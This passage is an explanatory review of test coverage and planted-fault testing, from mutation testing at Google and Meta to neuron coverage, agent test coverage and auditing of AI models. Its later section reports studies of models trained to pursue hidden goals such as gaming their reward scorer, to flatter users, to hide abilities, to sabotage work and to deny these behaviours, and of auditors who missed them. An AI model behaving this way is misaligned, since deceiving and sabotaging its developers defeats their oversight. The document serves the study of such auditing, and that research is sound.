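### Tests that assert the bug

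Developers often want tests because their code may already be wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with tests that the models had written from the faulty methods. Every correlation between coverage and bugs detected was now weak (below 0.4), even across models.

In one of their examples, a Java method should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, including a String, which is fixed, and a StringBuilder, which a program can edit. If a String and a StringBuilder both contain "abc", the method should return "equal". The faulty version uses String's own equality check, which returns "not equal" whenever the other object isn't a String.

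The researchers gave the same model each version of the code, using the same prompt template. The model wrote a test that expects the two texts to be equal when given the correct code, and a test that expects them to differ when given the faulty code.

| Code the model saw | What its test expects | Result on correct code | Result on faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Equal | Pass | Fail |
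| Faulty | Not equal | Fail | Pass |

Both tests run the faulty line, so they cover it equally. But the second test passes because of the bug. If a developer later fixed the method, that test would fail, and the developer might suspect the fix.

The refund filter shows that a better mutation score doesn't solve this. A model that saw only the original, faulty code could reasonably write a test that submits exactly $100 and expects the filter to pay. Adding this test to the ones at $50 and $200 raises the mutation score from 80% to 100%, because it kills the one surviving mutant, which is the correct program.

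Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation testing is also unsuitable for finding existing bugs, because it starts from a test suite that passes on the existing code. Any test that exposes a bug fails, so the engineer has to remove that test before mutation testing begins.

Automatic filters can have the same effect. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Meta's TestGen-LLM accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and raises coverage. Such a filter is sensible when the code is correct, but on the faulty text comparison it would reject the test that exposes the bug and could accept the one that asserts the buggy result.

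Models don't always copy the fault. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which models shown buggy code still wrote some tests that exposed the bugs, although far fewer than when shown correct code. They also cite a study by Hossain, Taylor and Dwyer in which documentation helped models work out what faulty code was meant to do. For the refund filter, one sentence stating the shop's rule might be enough for the model to write the right test at $100.

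A test of an organisation's control could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an auditor reads the shop's refund procedure and checks whether staff followed it for a sample of refunds. Split refunds would pass because the procedure allows them. A tester who started from the harm would try to get a large sum out of the shop without human review, and would succeed. Both tests would count towards control coverage, even though the auditor in the first would have accepted the defect as correct.

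This conclusion about audits is an inference from software, since Zhao, Zhou and Cohen didn't study auditors. Auditors are also supposed to judge a control's design separately from its operation, and whether they would notice the split refunds depends on how seriously they take the design review.

### Code around the model

Line coverage means little when the system under test is a neural network. An ordinary program treats two customers differently by running different branches of its code. A network runs mostly the same multiplications and additions for every customer, and its answers differ because the numbers going through them differ. Numbers learned in training, called weights, determine its behaviour. One harmless question to the shop's agent could therefore run nearly every line of the network's code without showing how the agent handles a fraudster.

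Coverage is still useful for the harness, the ordinary code around the model that passes its output to tools, keeps records and applies rules. The shop's refund filter is part of it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the developers of ten popular open-source agents had tested the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches, and killed 34% of the mutants.

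Line coverage varied widely between projects, from 5% for RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, to 93% for the coding agent Kimi Code. Ranking the ten agents by line coverage or by mutation score gives the same order for 44 of the 45 pairs. As in the comparison of Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues, this is partly because a test suite can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs. Even Kimi Code's tests missed 29% of the mutants.

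The low figures reflected real problems. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that generates tests for this part of the harness and ran it on the latest versions of the agents. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Better coverage of the harness would help safety, but it would still leave the model untested.

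### Neuron coverage

In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a kind of coverage for the network itself, in a paper on a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is a small computing unit in a network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. The idea was to count neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ all neurons

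Neurons are only loosely analogous to lines of code, because a neuron below the threshold still produces a number that may affect the result, while a line that never runs does nothing. Engineers can also usually say what a line is for, but they can seldom do so for a neuron.

Other researchers soon proposed variants. One divides each neuron's range of activations during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called boundary coverage, counts how often tests push neurons outside that range. But in 2019, Dong and colleagues reported limited correlation between coverage and a network's robustness, and in 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure. Most of this early research was on networks that classify images.

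In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models. The percentage depended heavily on the threshold. On classification tasks, the same inputs gave Meta's Llama 2 a neuron coverage of 97% with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75. For BERT, an older Google model, coverage was 100% at the lowest threshold, so no further test could raise it at that threshold.

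The main experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made small changes to the text. In one example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model give a wrong answer, while changing "How" to "Htow" did not. They then added either 5,000 inputs that caused errors or 5,000 that were merely noisy, and compared how much coverage rose.

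The coverage measures mostly responded to new text, whether or not the model got it wrong. For BERT, one set of inputs that caused errors raised boundary coverage from 50% to 70%, but harmless noise had almost the same effect. In models of BERT's type, noise raised boundary coverage by an average of 19.3 percentage points, compared with 19.8 for inputs that caused errors. Across all the measures and types of model, inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than noise did, on average.

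Coverage was better at detecting variety. The researchers built some test sets from many different texts and others from slight variations on a few, and coverage ranked them in the expected order in roughly four-fifths of cases. Coverage also usually rose when a test set included a second category of text instead of more examples of the first, and the full expected order held in 30 of 33 cases. A tester with thousands of similar prompts could treat low coverage as a warning that they lack variety, although counting the topics might be easier.

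Coverage can also guide a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered inputs at random, and 1,589 of them caused errors. They then ran searches that kept an altered input for further changes if it raised coverage.

| How the search chose inputs to build on | Errors among 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Neuron coverage and two boundary measures | 2,045 |

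The original measure found only 15 more errors than random search, which could easily be chance. Combining three measures found 29% more, a worthwhile improvement if the extra computing time is acceptable. This resembles the experiments on ordinary programs, where coverage helped people choose tests but didn't measure the tests' detection rate. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are likely to have, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to them.

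The problem with neuron coverage is more serious in safety testing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it should refuse, and a good set of safety tests contains many different ones. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added ordinary, harmless prompts to two sets of harmful ones. Neuron-level coverage, averaged over five measures and three models, rose by 22% on one set and 43% on the other. A company could therefore raise its coverage by adding harmless prompts, without testing any more jailbreaks.

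Wei and colleagues propose counting safety-related patterns instead of neurons. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and find the main directions in which its internal activations vary. They then measure a test set's coverage by how many of these directions, and which combinations, it activates. On the first set, adding harmless prompts raised this coverage by less than 1%.

That is a clear improvement, but the denominator now depends on the 100 prompts. If none of them concerns refund fraud, the resulting directions may not capture it, and a test set could score well without including any attempts at fraud. The researchers recommend choosing prompts that match the risks under test, which requires someone to list those risks first.

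### Coverage of what an agent does

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving answers, so engineers also want to know which actions they have tested. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no standard for sufficient agent testing is widely accepted. Line and branch coverage don't measure which tool an agent picks, what it keeps in memory or how it carries out a multi-step task. Practitioners use their own judgment about unusual cases and acceptable failure rates.

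*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes five separate percentages, which cover tools, paths, states, boundaries and models. The simplest is:

tool coverage = tools the agent used during testing ÷ tools available to it

If an agent has ten tools and uses three during testing, tool coverage is 30%, and testers should probably try the other seven. But one trivial use is enough to cover a tool. If the shop's agent pays a single $1 refund during testing, the payment tool counts as covered, just as it would after a thousand attempts at fraud. *AgentAssay* acknowledges this limit and uses boundary coverage to measure the variety of inputs.

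Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for dangers that existing safety benchmarks miss. Their method, SafeAudit, turns a benchmark's cases into short safety rules and keeps a small set that together prevent all the unsafe behaviour in those cases. An AI model then lists sequences of actions that the agent could take with its tools, and writes new situations in which they might go wrong even though the user isn't an attacker. For instance, a search may return several matching records, and the agent may pick one without asking. In the shop, that could send a refund to the wrong customer.

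The researchers add the benchmark's rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and remove each new case that becomes safe. The remainder gives a measure of what the benchmark left out:

uncovered rate = new cases still unsafe after all the rules ÷ new cases generated

The measured uncovered rate was more than 20% across three benchmarks and 12 environments. An agent could therefore behave safely in every benchmark case, with the benchmark's lessons written into its instructions, and still act unsafely in many situations involving the same tools.

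SafeAudit deliberately searches for unsafe behavior, so the figure doesn't mean that agents behave unsafely in a fifth of ordinary conversations. It may also overstate the gaps in the benchmarks, because when an agent disobeys a rule that clearly applies, the case counts as uncovered even though the benchmark included that danger. Another AI model judged which actions were unsafe. The main experiment used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so a current agent might do better.

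The share that the benchmarks miss could be higher than 20%. Chen, Yan and colleagues don't claim to have found every unsafe situation, because an agent could meet endlessly many situations. As they generated more cases, the uncovered share kept rising.

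## Planting known faults to measure a test

Coverage doesn't show how likely a test is to catch a fault. A tester can find out by planting faults on purpose, running the test and counting how many it catches:

measured detection rate = planted faults caught ÷ planted faults

A mutation score is the share of deliberately planted software faults that a set of tests catches. Security teams measure a similar rate by sending their own staff fake phishing emails, and AI developers do so by training a model to misbehave and asking auditors to work out what is wrong with it. The rate for planted faults is a good estimate for real faults only if the real ones are about as hard to find.

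### Mutation testing step by step

A mutation tool starts with a program that passes all its tests. It then applies rules, called operators, that each make one small change. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, describe the five operators that Google uses:

| Operator | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a + b becomes a − b |
| Logical | "a and b" becomes "a or b", or just "a" |
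| Comparison | a > b becomes a ≥ b |
| Single value | the program adds 1 to a, or "b" becomes "not b" |
| Removal | a statement disappears |

The tool runs the tests on each mutant. It can skip tests that don't run the changed line, because they can't detect the change. An engineer then looks at the surviving mutants. For example, the logical operator can delete the condition about new accounts from the shop's two-condition filter. If no test uses a new account, this mutant survives, and the engineer can see that such a test is missing.

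Many surviving mutants aren't worth writing a test for. For example, a Java programmer can reserve room for 64 items in a list, and a mutant might reserve room for only 16. The list grows as items are added, so the program's results stay the same. A test could detect the change by measuring memory, but it would also fail whenever someone adjusted this harmless detail. Petrović and colleagues call such mutants unproductive, along with those that are trivially equivalent to the original program. Google's developers at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive.

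Mutation testing is also slow. If a program has 10,000 mutants and its full set of tests takes a minute to run, one computer could take a week to test every mutant.

The method assumes what is called the coupling effect, that tests which catch small, simple faults will usually catch complicated ones too. Mutants are mostly simpler than real mistakes, so without this effect a mutation score would be a poor measure of how well tests catch real faults. Experiments have found that mutation scores correlate with real fault detection, though researchers dispute how strongly.

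### Methods that run but go unchecked

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, planted a very crude fault by emptying a whole Java method, then ran every test that had executed that method. If the method had to return a value, they tried two fixed values, such as true and false, and counted the method as tested if either one made a test fail.

One of their examples is a program that keeps a running total. A test starts at 0, adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test runs all of the code, so coverage is 100%. But if the method that adds numbers is empty, the total stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

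The researchers studied six open-source projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and eight with system tests, which run large parts of a program and often compare only the end result. On average, they could remove 11% of the methods that ran in the projects with unit tests, and 35% in those with system tests, without any test failing.

| Project | Type of test | Methods that ran | Share of those whose removal no test noticed | Methods that ran and were checked |
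|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Commons Lang | Unit | 93% | 2% | 91% |
| Apache Commons Math | Unit | 85% | 11% | 76% |
| Histone | System | 73% | 25% | 55% |
| Predictor | System | 72% | 53% | 34% |
| LittleProxy | System | 45% | 71% | 13% |

Histone and Predictor have nearly the same coverage, but Histone's tests check far more of the code. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, which summarises the study, treats the share of methods checked as an upper limit on the detection rate. A suite that doesn't detect an empty method is unlikely to detect a small mistake inside it, and may miss the small mistake even if it does detect the empty method.

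The type of test probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two groups contained different projects, and DaisyDiff's system tests missed only 6% of the removals. For the second group, the researchers also ignored any unit tests the projects had. Some of the missed removals involved methods that hardly matter, such as those that produce text for debugging. But in 11 of the 14 projects, Niedermayr and colleagues judged from the methods' names that more than half of the missed removals were of medium or high severity.

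The shop could do the same with its controls. An end-to-end test of the refund agent runs many controls at once and may check only whether the money went out. In a test copy of the system, an engineer could switch off one control at a time and repeat the tests. If every test still passes with the filter off, for example, either another control stops the same refunds or no test checks the filter.

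### Mutation testing at Google

Google has about 2 billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so it can't plant faults everywhere. Its tool plants them only in lines that a developer has just changed and that existing tests run, with at most one mutant per line. The developer and the reviewers see a few of the mutants that the tests missed while they discuss the change, and can mark any of them as not useful. Engineers turned this feedback into more than a hundred rules about code to leave alone, such as lines that only write to a log. The share of mutants that developers considered productive rose from 15% to 89%.

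Google uses planted faults to improve its tests, but it doesn't calculate a mutation score, which is the share of planted faults that the tests detect across a whole program. Calculating the score would take too much computation, and Petrović and colleagues found no way to present it that would help developers decide what to do next.

Tests do seem to improve when developers are shown mutants. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they tended to change when they edited it again, and the fewer new mutants survived. Test code did not grow in this way in files whose developers saw only coverage results. Projects chose whether to use mutation testing, so developers on those that did may already have cared more about tests.

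The same study examined the coupling effect with 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. All the bugs were in code that existing tests ran, so measuring line coverage would not have revealed them. For each bug, the researchers generated mutants of the affected lines and looked for one that the existing tests missed but the test added with the fix caught. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. If a developer had seen such a mutant and written a good test for it, that test would probably have exposed the bug.

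That 70% is the share of bugs for which mutation testing would have given the developer a useful hint, and the developer would still have had to act on it. It is not the detection rate of Google's tests, which had missed all 1,502 bugs.

The researchers also examined 50 of the bugs with no such mutant. Stronger or additional operators might have helped with 27 of them. For the other 23, the researchers could think of no suitable operator, often because the mistake was in a configuration or a specification. If the sample is typical, mutation operators could not cover about 14% of all the bugs, close to the 17% that Just and colleagues found in their smaller set of Java faults. Mutation testing can help show that a program carries out its rule correctly, but it can't show that the rule is the right one.

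### Faults written by a language model

Standard operators plant the same kinds of mistakes in every program, but a company may worry about a particular harm. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that plants privacy bugs. An engineer describes the concern and gives an example of an earlier bug. A language model then writes a mutant, a version of some code with a similar bug in it. ACH keeps the mutant only if the program still builds and passes all the existing tests, so it keeps only faults that those tests miss. The model then judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original code, and writes a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

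Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The model produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests, and it classified 4,660 of those as different from the original. ACH produced 571 tests that caught such faults. Of these tests, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that raise coverage would have discarded almost half.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, but thought that only 36% of those they rated were related to privacy. They often accepted the others for covering an edge case. Acceptance varied between teams, from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger, which Foster and colleagues think may reflect different team cultures.

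The model initially found only 47% of the equivalent mutants, meaning those that changed nothing. One reason was that it sometimes added a comment saying there was a bug without changing any code, then relied on that comment when judging the mutant. Once the researchers removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, the system found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of those it called equivalent really were. The researchers attribute these results mostly to the mutants, which tended to be either obviously different from the original code or obviously the same.

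ACH's tests must pass on today's code, so they can catch future mistakes but not existing ones. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to look for bugs in new code. When a developer submits a risky change, a model infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It plants those mistakes in the old code, writes tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the new code. If a test fails, the new code may contain one of these mistakes. This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% for ordinary mutation-guided tests.

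Most failing tests are false alarms, because a change is supposed to alter what the program does. Becker and colleagues generated 22,126 tests with this and other methods, filtered the failures, and asked engineers about 41 of them. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so the effort was probably worthwhile. But nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed, so the detection rate can't be calculated from the eight they found.

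### Covert tests of people

Planted faults can test employees too. In simulated phishing, a security team sends staff a harmless imitation of a fraudulent email and counts how many people click on it or report it. An inspector can also carry a dummy weapon through a checkpoint. The tests are covert because people tend to be more careful when they know somebody is checking.

Suppose the shop's manager secretly submits 20 improper refund requests to the employee who reviews escalated payments. The employee stops 18, a detection rate of 90%. With only 20 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the employee stopped 180 out of 200, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%. The manager should also count how many proper refunds the employee rejected, because an employee who rejected every request would stop all 20 improper ones.

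The manager can then estimate how much real fraud there was:

estimated real frauds = real frauds stopped ÷ share of planted frauds stopped

If the employee also stopped 9 real frauds that month, the estimated total is 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10, so one probably got through. This assumes that real frauds are as easy to spot as the ones the manager planted. If the employee notices only 45% of real frauds, there were about 20, and about 11 got through, but the manager would have seen the same figures.

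The result of a test depends on which faults are planted. The same staff will do better on a phishing test if the emails are full of spelling mistakes than if they closely imitate the company's own payroll emails. A company that reports only the percentage of staff who passed can therefore improve it by making the fake emails easier to spot.

### AI models with planted flaws

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

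People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activations. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were crucial. The developers had used this model while building the agents, so the rates could be lower on an unfamiliar one.

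Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, some models always flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the behaviour at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

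The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts and returned the results, raised this to 58%. Interpretability tools did worse than the best prompting tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22%, apparently because it led the agent to investigate problems the model didn't have.

Giving an auditor more access doesn't guarantee a better audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use a tool or misread its output. In one case, a tool pointed to programming problems with set inputs and outputs, which were closely related to the planted habit of cheating on programming tests. The agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the habit.

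Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used planted flaws to build an auditing tool as well as to test one. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such a model describe its own behaviour. To use the add-on, an auditor must be able to modify the model. On the same 56 models, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The improvement may be small, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

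The add-on can also produce false claims. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that another group had trained to hide some of their abilities. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the add-on, 33% of their answers described hidden abilities of some kind, but so did about 16% of the answers from similar models without that flaw.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, measured false alarms by including models with no planted flaw. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent then held about 2,100 conversations with the models, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

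The researcher identified all five correctly, but the agent's own report and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but it lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other bad behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

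| Planted flaw | Who looked, and with what | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden goal | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| The same goal | Anthropic's agent, with chat, training data and interpretability tools | 13% of attempts, or 42% with many agents combined |
| 14 behaviours in 56 models | Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, with chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| The same behaviours | The same agent, with the best prompting tool | 58% of attempts |
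| The same behaviours | Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, used by an agent | 59% of attempts |
| Open sabotage in three models | Treutlein and colleagues' automated agent | 1 of 3 models |
| The same sabotage | A researcher with that agent's results | 3 of 3 models |

Some of these samples are very small. Even if an audit like the last one caught only 37% of such saboteurs, it would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Most of the auditors also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, auditors would have to decide whether the model had a flaw at all, and nobody would tell them when to stop looking.

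### Planted faults that are too easy

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) compared planted bugs with real ones by running eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of computing time. In the 16 programs that came from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 planted bugs (85%) but none of the 50 known real bugs.

The planted bugs tended to sit close to the path that ordinary inputs take through a program, and simple conditions often triggered them. This made the bugs easy to confirm, but also easy for a fuzzer to reach. Bundt and colleagues found that newer tools planted bugs that were harder to find, though still significantly easier than real ones. The real bugs may also have been unusually hard to find, since testing had probably removed many of the easy ones before release.

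Planted flaws in AI models can be unrealistic in a similar way. Researchers usually create them with fine-tuning, a further round of training, often on examples about a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such narrow training leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. A flaw that arose during ordinary, varied training might leave no such trace, so interpretability tools that succeed in these tests may not succeed in real audits.

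Success also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test set, the average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours but were trained differently. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditors who could only talk to a model were much more successful when the model readily voiced its planted bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

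If planted faults are easier to catch than real ones, a safety estimate based on them can be far too optimistic. In the earlier example of a company that had tested 95 of its 100 controls, a detection rate of 90% left an expected 1.5 faulty controls, while a rate of 30% left 7.4. If the company measured 90% on easy planted faults but its tests caught only 30% of real faults, its estimate of the faulty controls left would be about a fifth of what it should be.

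Researchers have tried to make planted faults more realistic. Bundt and colleagues recommend placing bugs farther from commonly run code and giving them more complicated triggers. Meta bases its mutants on real bugs its engineers made. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training removes most of the traces that training leaves, although it sometimes weakens the planted flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in several ways because a tool that works on one kind of model may fail on another, and they don't know which kind future models will resemble.

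Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. The models in that test set were trained not to admit what they did, and a model with an accidental flaw might not have had such training. In Anthropic's sabotage experiment, even the harmless versions behaved worse than the company's released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have succeeded without human help if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

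A poor result on easy faults is informative even if the faults are unrealistic. If an employee misses half of a set of clumsy fake refunds, they will probably miss at least half of a skilled fraudster's. Catching most of the clumsy ones is much less informative, because the employee might still miss better fakes.

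## Coverage and defects in deployed software

Planted faults are substitutes for the mistakes that reach customers. Researchers can also study those mistakes directly by measuring a program's test coverage at release and then counting the bugs users report. These bugs are real, but the developers decide which code to test, and they don't choose it at random.

### Bug reports in open-source projects

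Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, studied 100 open-source Java projects of 5,000 to 238,000 lines. They picked releases at least six months old, to give users time to find bugs, and measured coverage with a tool that combines lines and branches. Coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93% and averaged 38%.

Across 100 projects, the rank correlation between coverage and the number of bugs was −0.06, which is not significantly different from zero. The correlation between coverage and bugs per line was 0.16, so higher coverage went with slightly more bugs per line, but this was also not significant. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from coverage, since the 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.25 to 0.14.

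Kochhar and colleagues found a correlation of −0.36 between bugs and a project's coverage divided by its complexity, which is roughly the number of decisions in its code. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) still cites this measure, but it probably reflects project size, because small projects have few decisions and few bugs. The correlation disappeared when the researchers compared projects of similar size and when they counted bugs per line.

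The same study compared 33,798 individual files. The bug rates below follow from its totals:

| Coverage of the file | Files | Bugs per 1,000 files | Bugs per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 20,212 | 29 | 27 |
| 30% to 60% | 2,734 | 31 | 22 |
| 60% to 80% | 3,644 | 21 | 16 |
| 80% or more | 7,208 | 13 | 14 |

The best-covered files had about half as many bugs per line as the worst-covered ones. Yet the rank correlation between line coverage and bugs was −0.02, and Kochhar and colleagues concluded that there was no correlation. Both figures can be right because at most 2.5% of the files had any recorded bug. Nearly all the files therefore tie at zero, which keeps the rank correlation close to zero even if coverage halves the bug rate. The ceiling on yes/no correlations causes the same problem in laboratory studies.

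The researchers also fitted a statistical model that controlled for a file's complexity, number of recent changes and links to other files. Each extra percentage point of branch coverage was associated with about 0.3% fewer bugs. At that rate, going from 40% to 80% coverage would mean about 11% fewer bugs, a small effect that could still be worthwhile.

The file-level data is missing many bugs. Developers often fixed a bug without mentioning its number in the project's history, so the researchers could not tell which file had contained it. The projects had about 2,270 reported bugs, but the file-level count is only 841. If careful developers both record their fixes and write more tests, well-covered files will look worse than they are.

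### Field problems in commercial products

Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong had asked the same question in 2009 about two commercial products, Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. According to Kochhar and colleagues, files with higher coverage had slightly fewer post-release defects at Avaya but more at Microsoft. Once Mockus and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how often developers had changed a file, higher coverage was associated with fewer defects in both products.

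They also found that testing effort rose exponentially with coverage, while the reduction in field problems rose only linearly, as quoted in lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020). Suppose every ten points of coverage prevent five field problems, and each ten points take twice as much work as the ten before. If going from 50% to 60% takes 10 days, going from 80% to 90% takes 80, so the work per problem prevented rises from 2 days to 16. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how bad the problems are, so the right level of coverage is probably different for a payment system and a photo album.

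The clearest result in favour of coverage comes from SAP HANA, a large commercial database system. For *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017), Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues collected 16,215 bug fixes over a year and checked whether each one changed code that the tests had been running. If coverage made no difference, a product with 70% coverage should have about 70% of its bugs in covered code. The researchers split the year into 72 periods, and in 70 of them covered code had fewer bugs than expected.

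Bugs in covered code were still common. About 51% of the fixes changed covered code, 38% changed uncovered code, and the rest were unclear. SAP keeps its coverage figure secret, but it was probably somewhat above 62%, since Bach and colleagues counted the unclear cases as covered and still found fewer fixes in covered code than expected. They describe the reduction in bugs as not large. They also decline to say that testing caused it, because code that is hard to test, such as the handling of rare errors, may be both uncovered and unusually buggy.

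Other studies found little or no link between unit testing and defects. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis, 2019) matched 126,026 crash reports from one release of Eclipse, a programming tool, with coverage of its code. Methods with unit tests didn't appear in fewer crashes. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (Gren and Antinyan, 2019) surveyed 235 people at seven organisations and examined defects at one of them, and found weak correlations or none.

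Crash reports are a rough measure of where faults are. They list the methods that were running at the time of the crash, but Chioteli and colleagues cite earlier work on Eclipse in which only 40% of bugs were fixed in the first method listed. A well-tested method can therefore appear in the report of a crash that another method caused. Crash reports also omit faults that produce wrong results without causing a crash.

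### Why tested code can have more bugs

Suppose the shop with the refund agent has ten complicated programs that handle payments and ten simple ones that print labels. Without tests, users would report 20 bugs a year in each payment program and 4 in each label program. The engineers test only the payment programs, and the tests prevent half of the bugs. Users then report 10 bugs a year in each tested program and 4 in each untested one. Someone who compares the two groups will find two and a half times as many bugs in the tested programs, even though testing halved the number of bugs in those programs.

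Heavy use has a similar effect. Users will report a fault within hours if it is in a feature that a million people use every day, but they may never report the same fault in a menu that few people open. Developers also tend to test popular features more, so reported bugs and coverage rise together. This may partly explain the results from Windows Vista and Eclipse.

Good teams distort the comparison in the other direction, making coverage look more effective than it is. Three Google engineers, Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), call it an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects. In their experience, teams that take coverage seriously also start to care more about quality and write code that is easier to test and review, which often reduces defects in the long run. A company that ordered its teams to reach 90% coverage might get the tests without these other improvements.

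Researchers can adjust for these factors only if they know about them and can measure them. Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, plan to do this more systematically than earlier studies. They drew a diagram of how they think the relevant factors influence one another, including the type and complexity of a change, the developer's experience and the thoroughness of review. They then intend to use 20 large JavaScript and TypeScript projects to estimate how the chance that a change introduces a bug varies with coverage.

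The researchers published their plan before the results so that nobody can adjust the method to get a more favorable result. One of their predictions is that the benefit levels off at high coverage, a pattern Mockus and colleagues had looked for and not found. The estimate still depends on the diagram. If a team's general carefulness affects bugs in ways that the measured variables don't capture, the estimate will attribute some of that effect to coverage.

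### Coverage at Google

*Code Coverage at Google* (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that measured line coverage for a billion lines of code every day. The system also measured coverage for each proposed change and showed the author and reviewers which lines were covered. It counted only tests that run on a single machine, so code with low coverage may still have been tested in other ways.

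Google set no company-wide minimum for code coverage. Projects could choose voluntary levels of 60%, 75% or 90% project coverage, which the company's guidance calls "acceptable", "commendable" and "exemplary". Arguelles and colleagues would rather see teams go from 30% to 70% than from 90% to 95%, though they consider 99% a reasonable goal for new code. They also think which lines are uncovered matters more than how many, because a person can look at those lines and decide if the risk is acceptable.

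Of the 512 Google developers who answered a survey, 45% said they often or very often found coverage useful when writing a change. But only 17% of those asked replied, and developers who ignore coverage may have been less likely to respond. Ivanković and colleagues didn't claim that coverage had improved Google's software, since they knew of no single reliable measure of code quality to compare it with.

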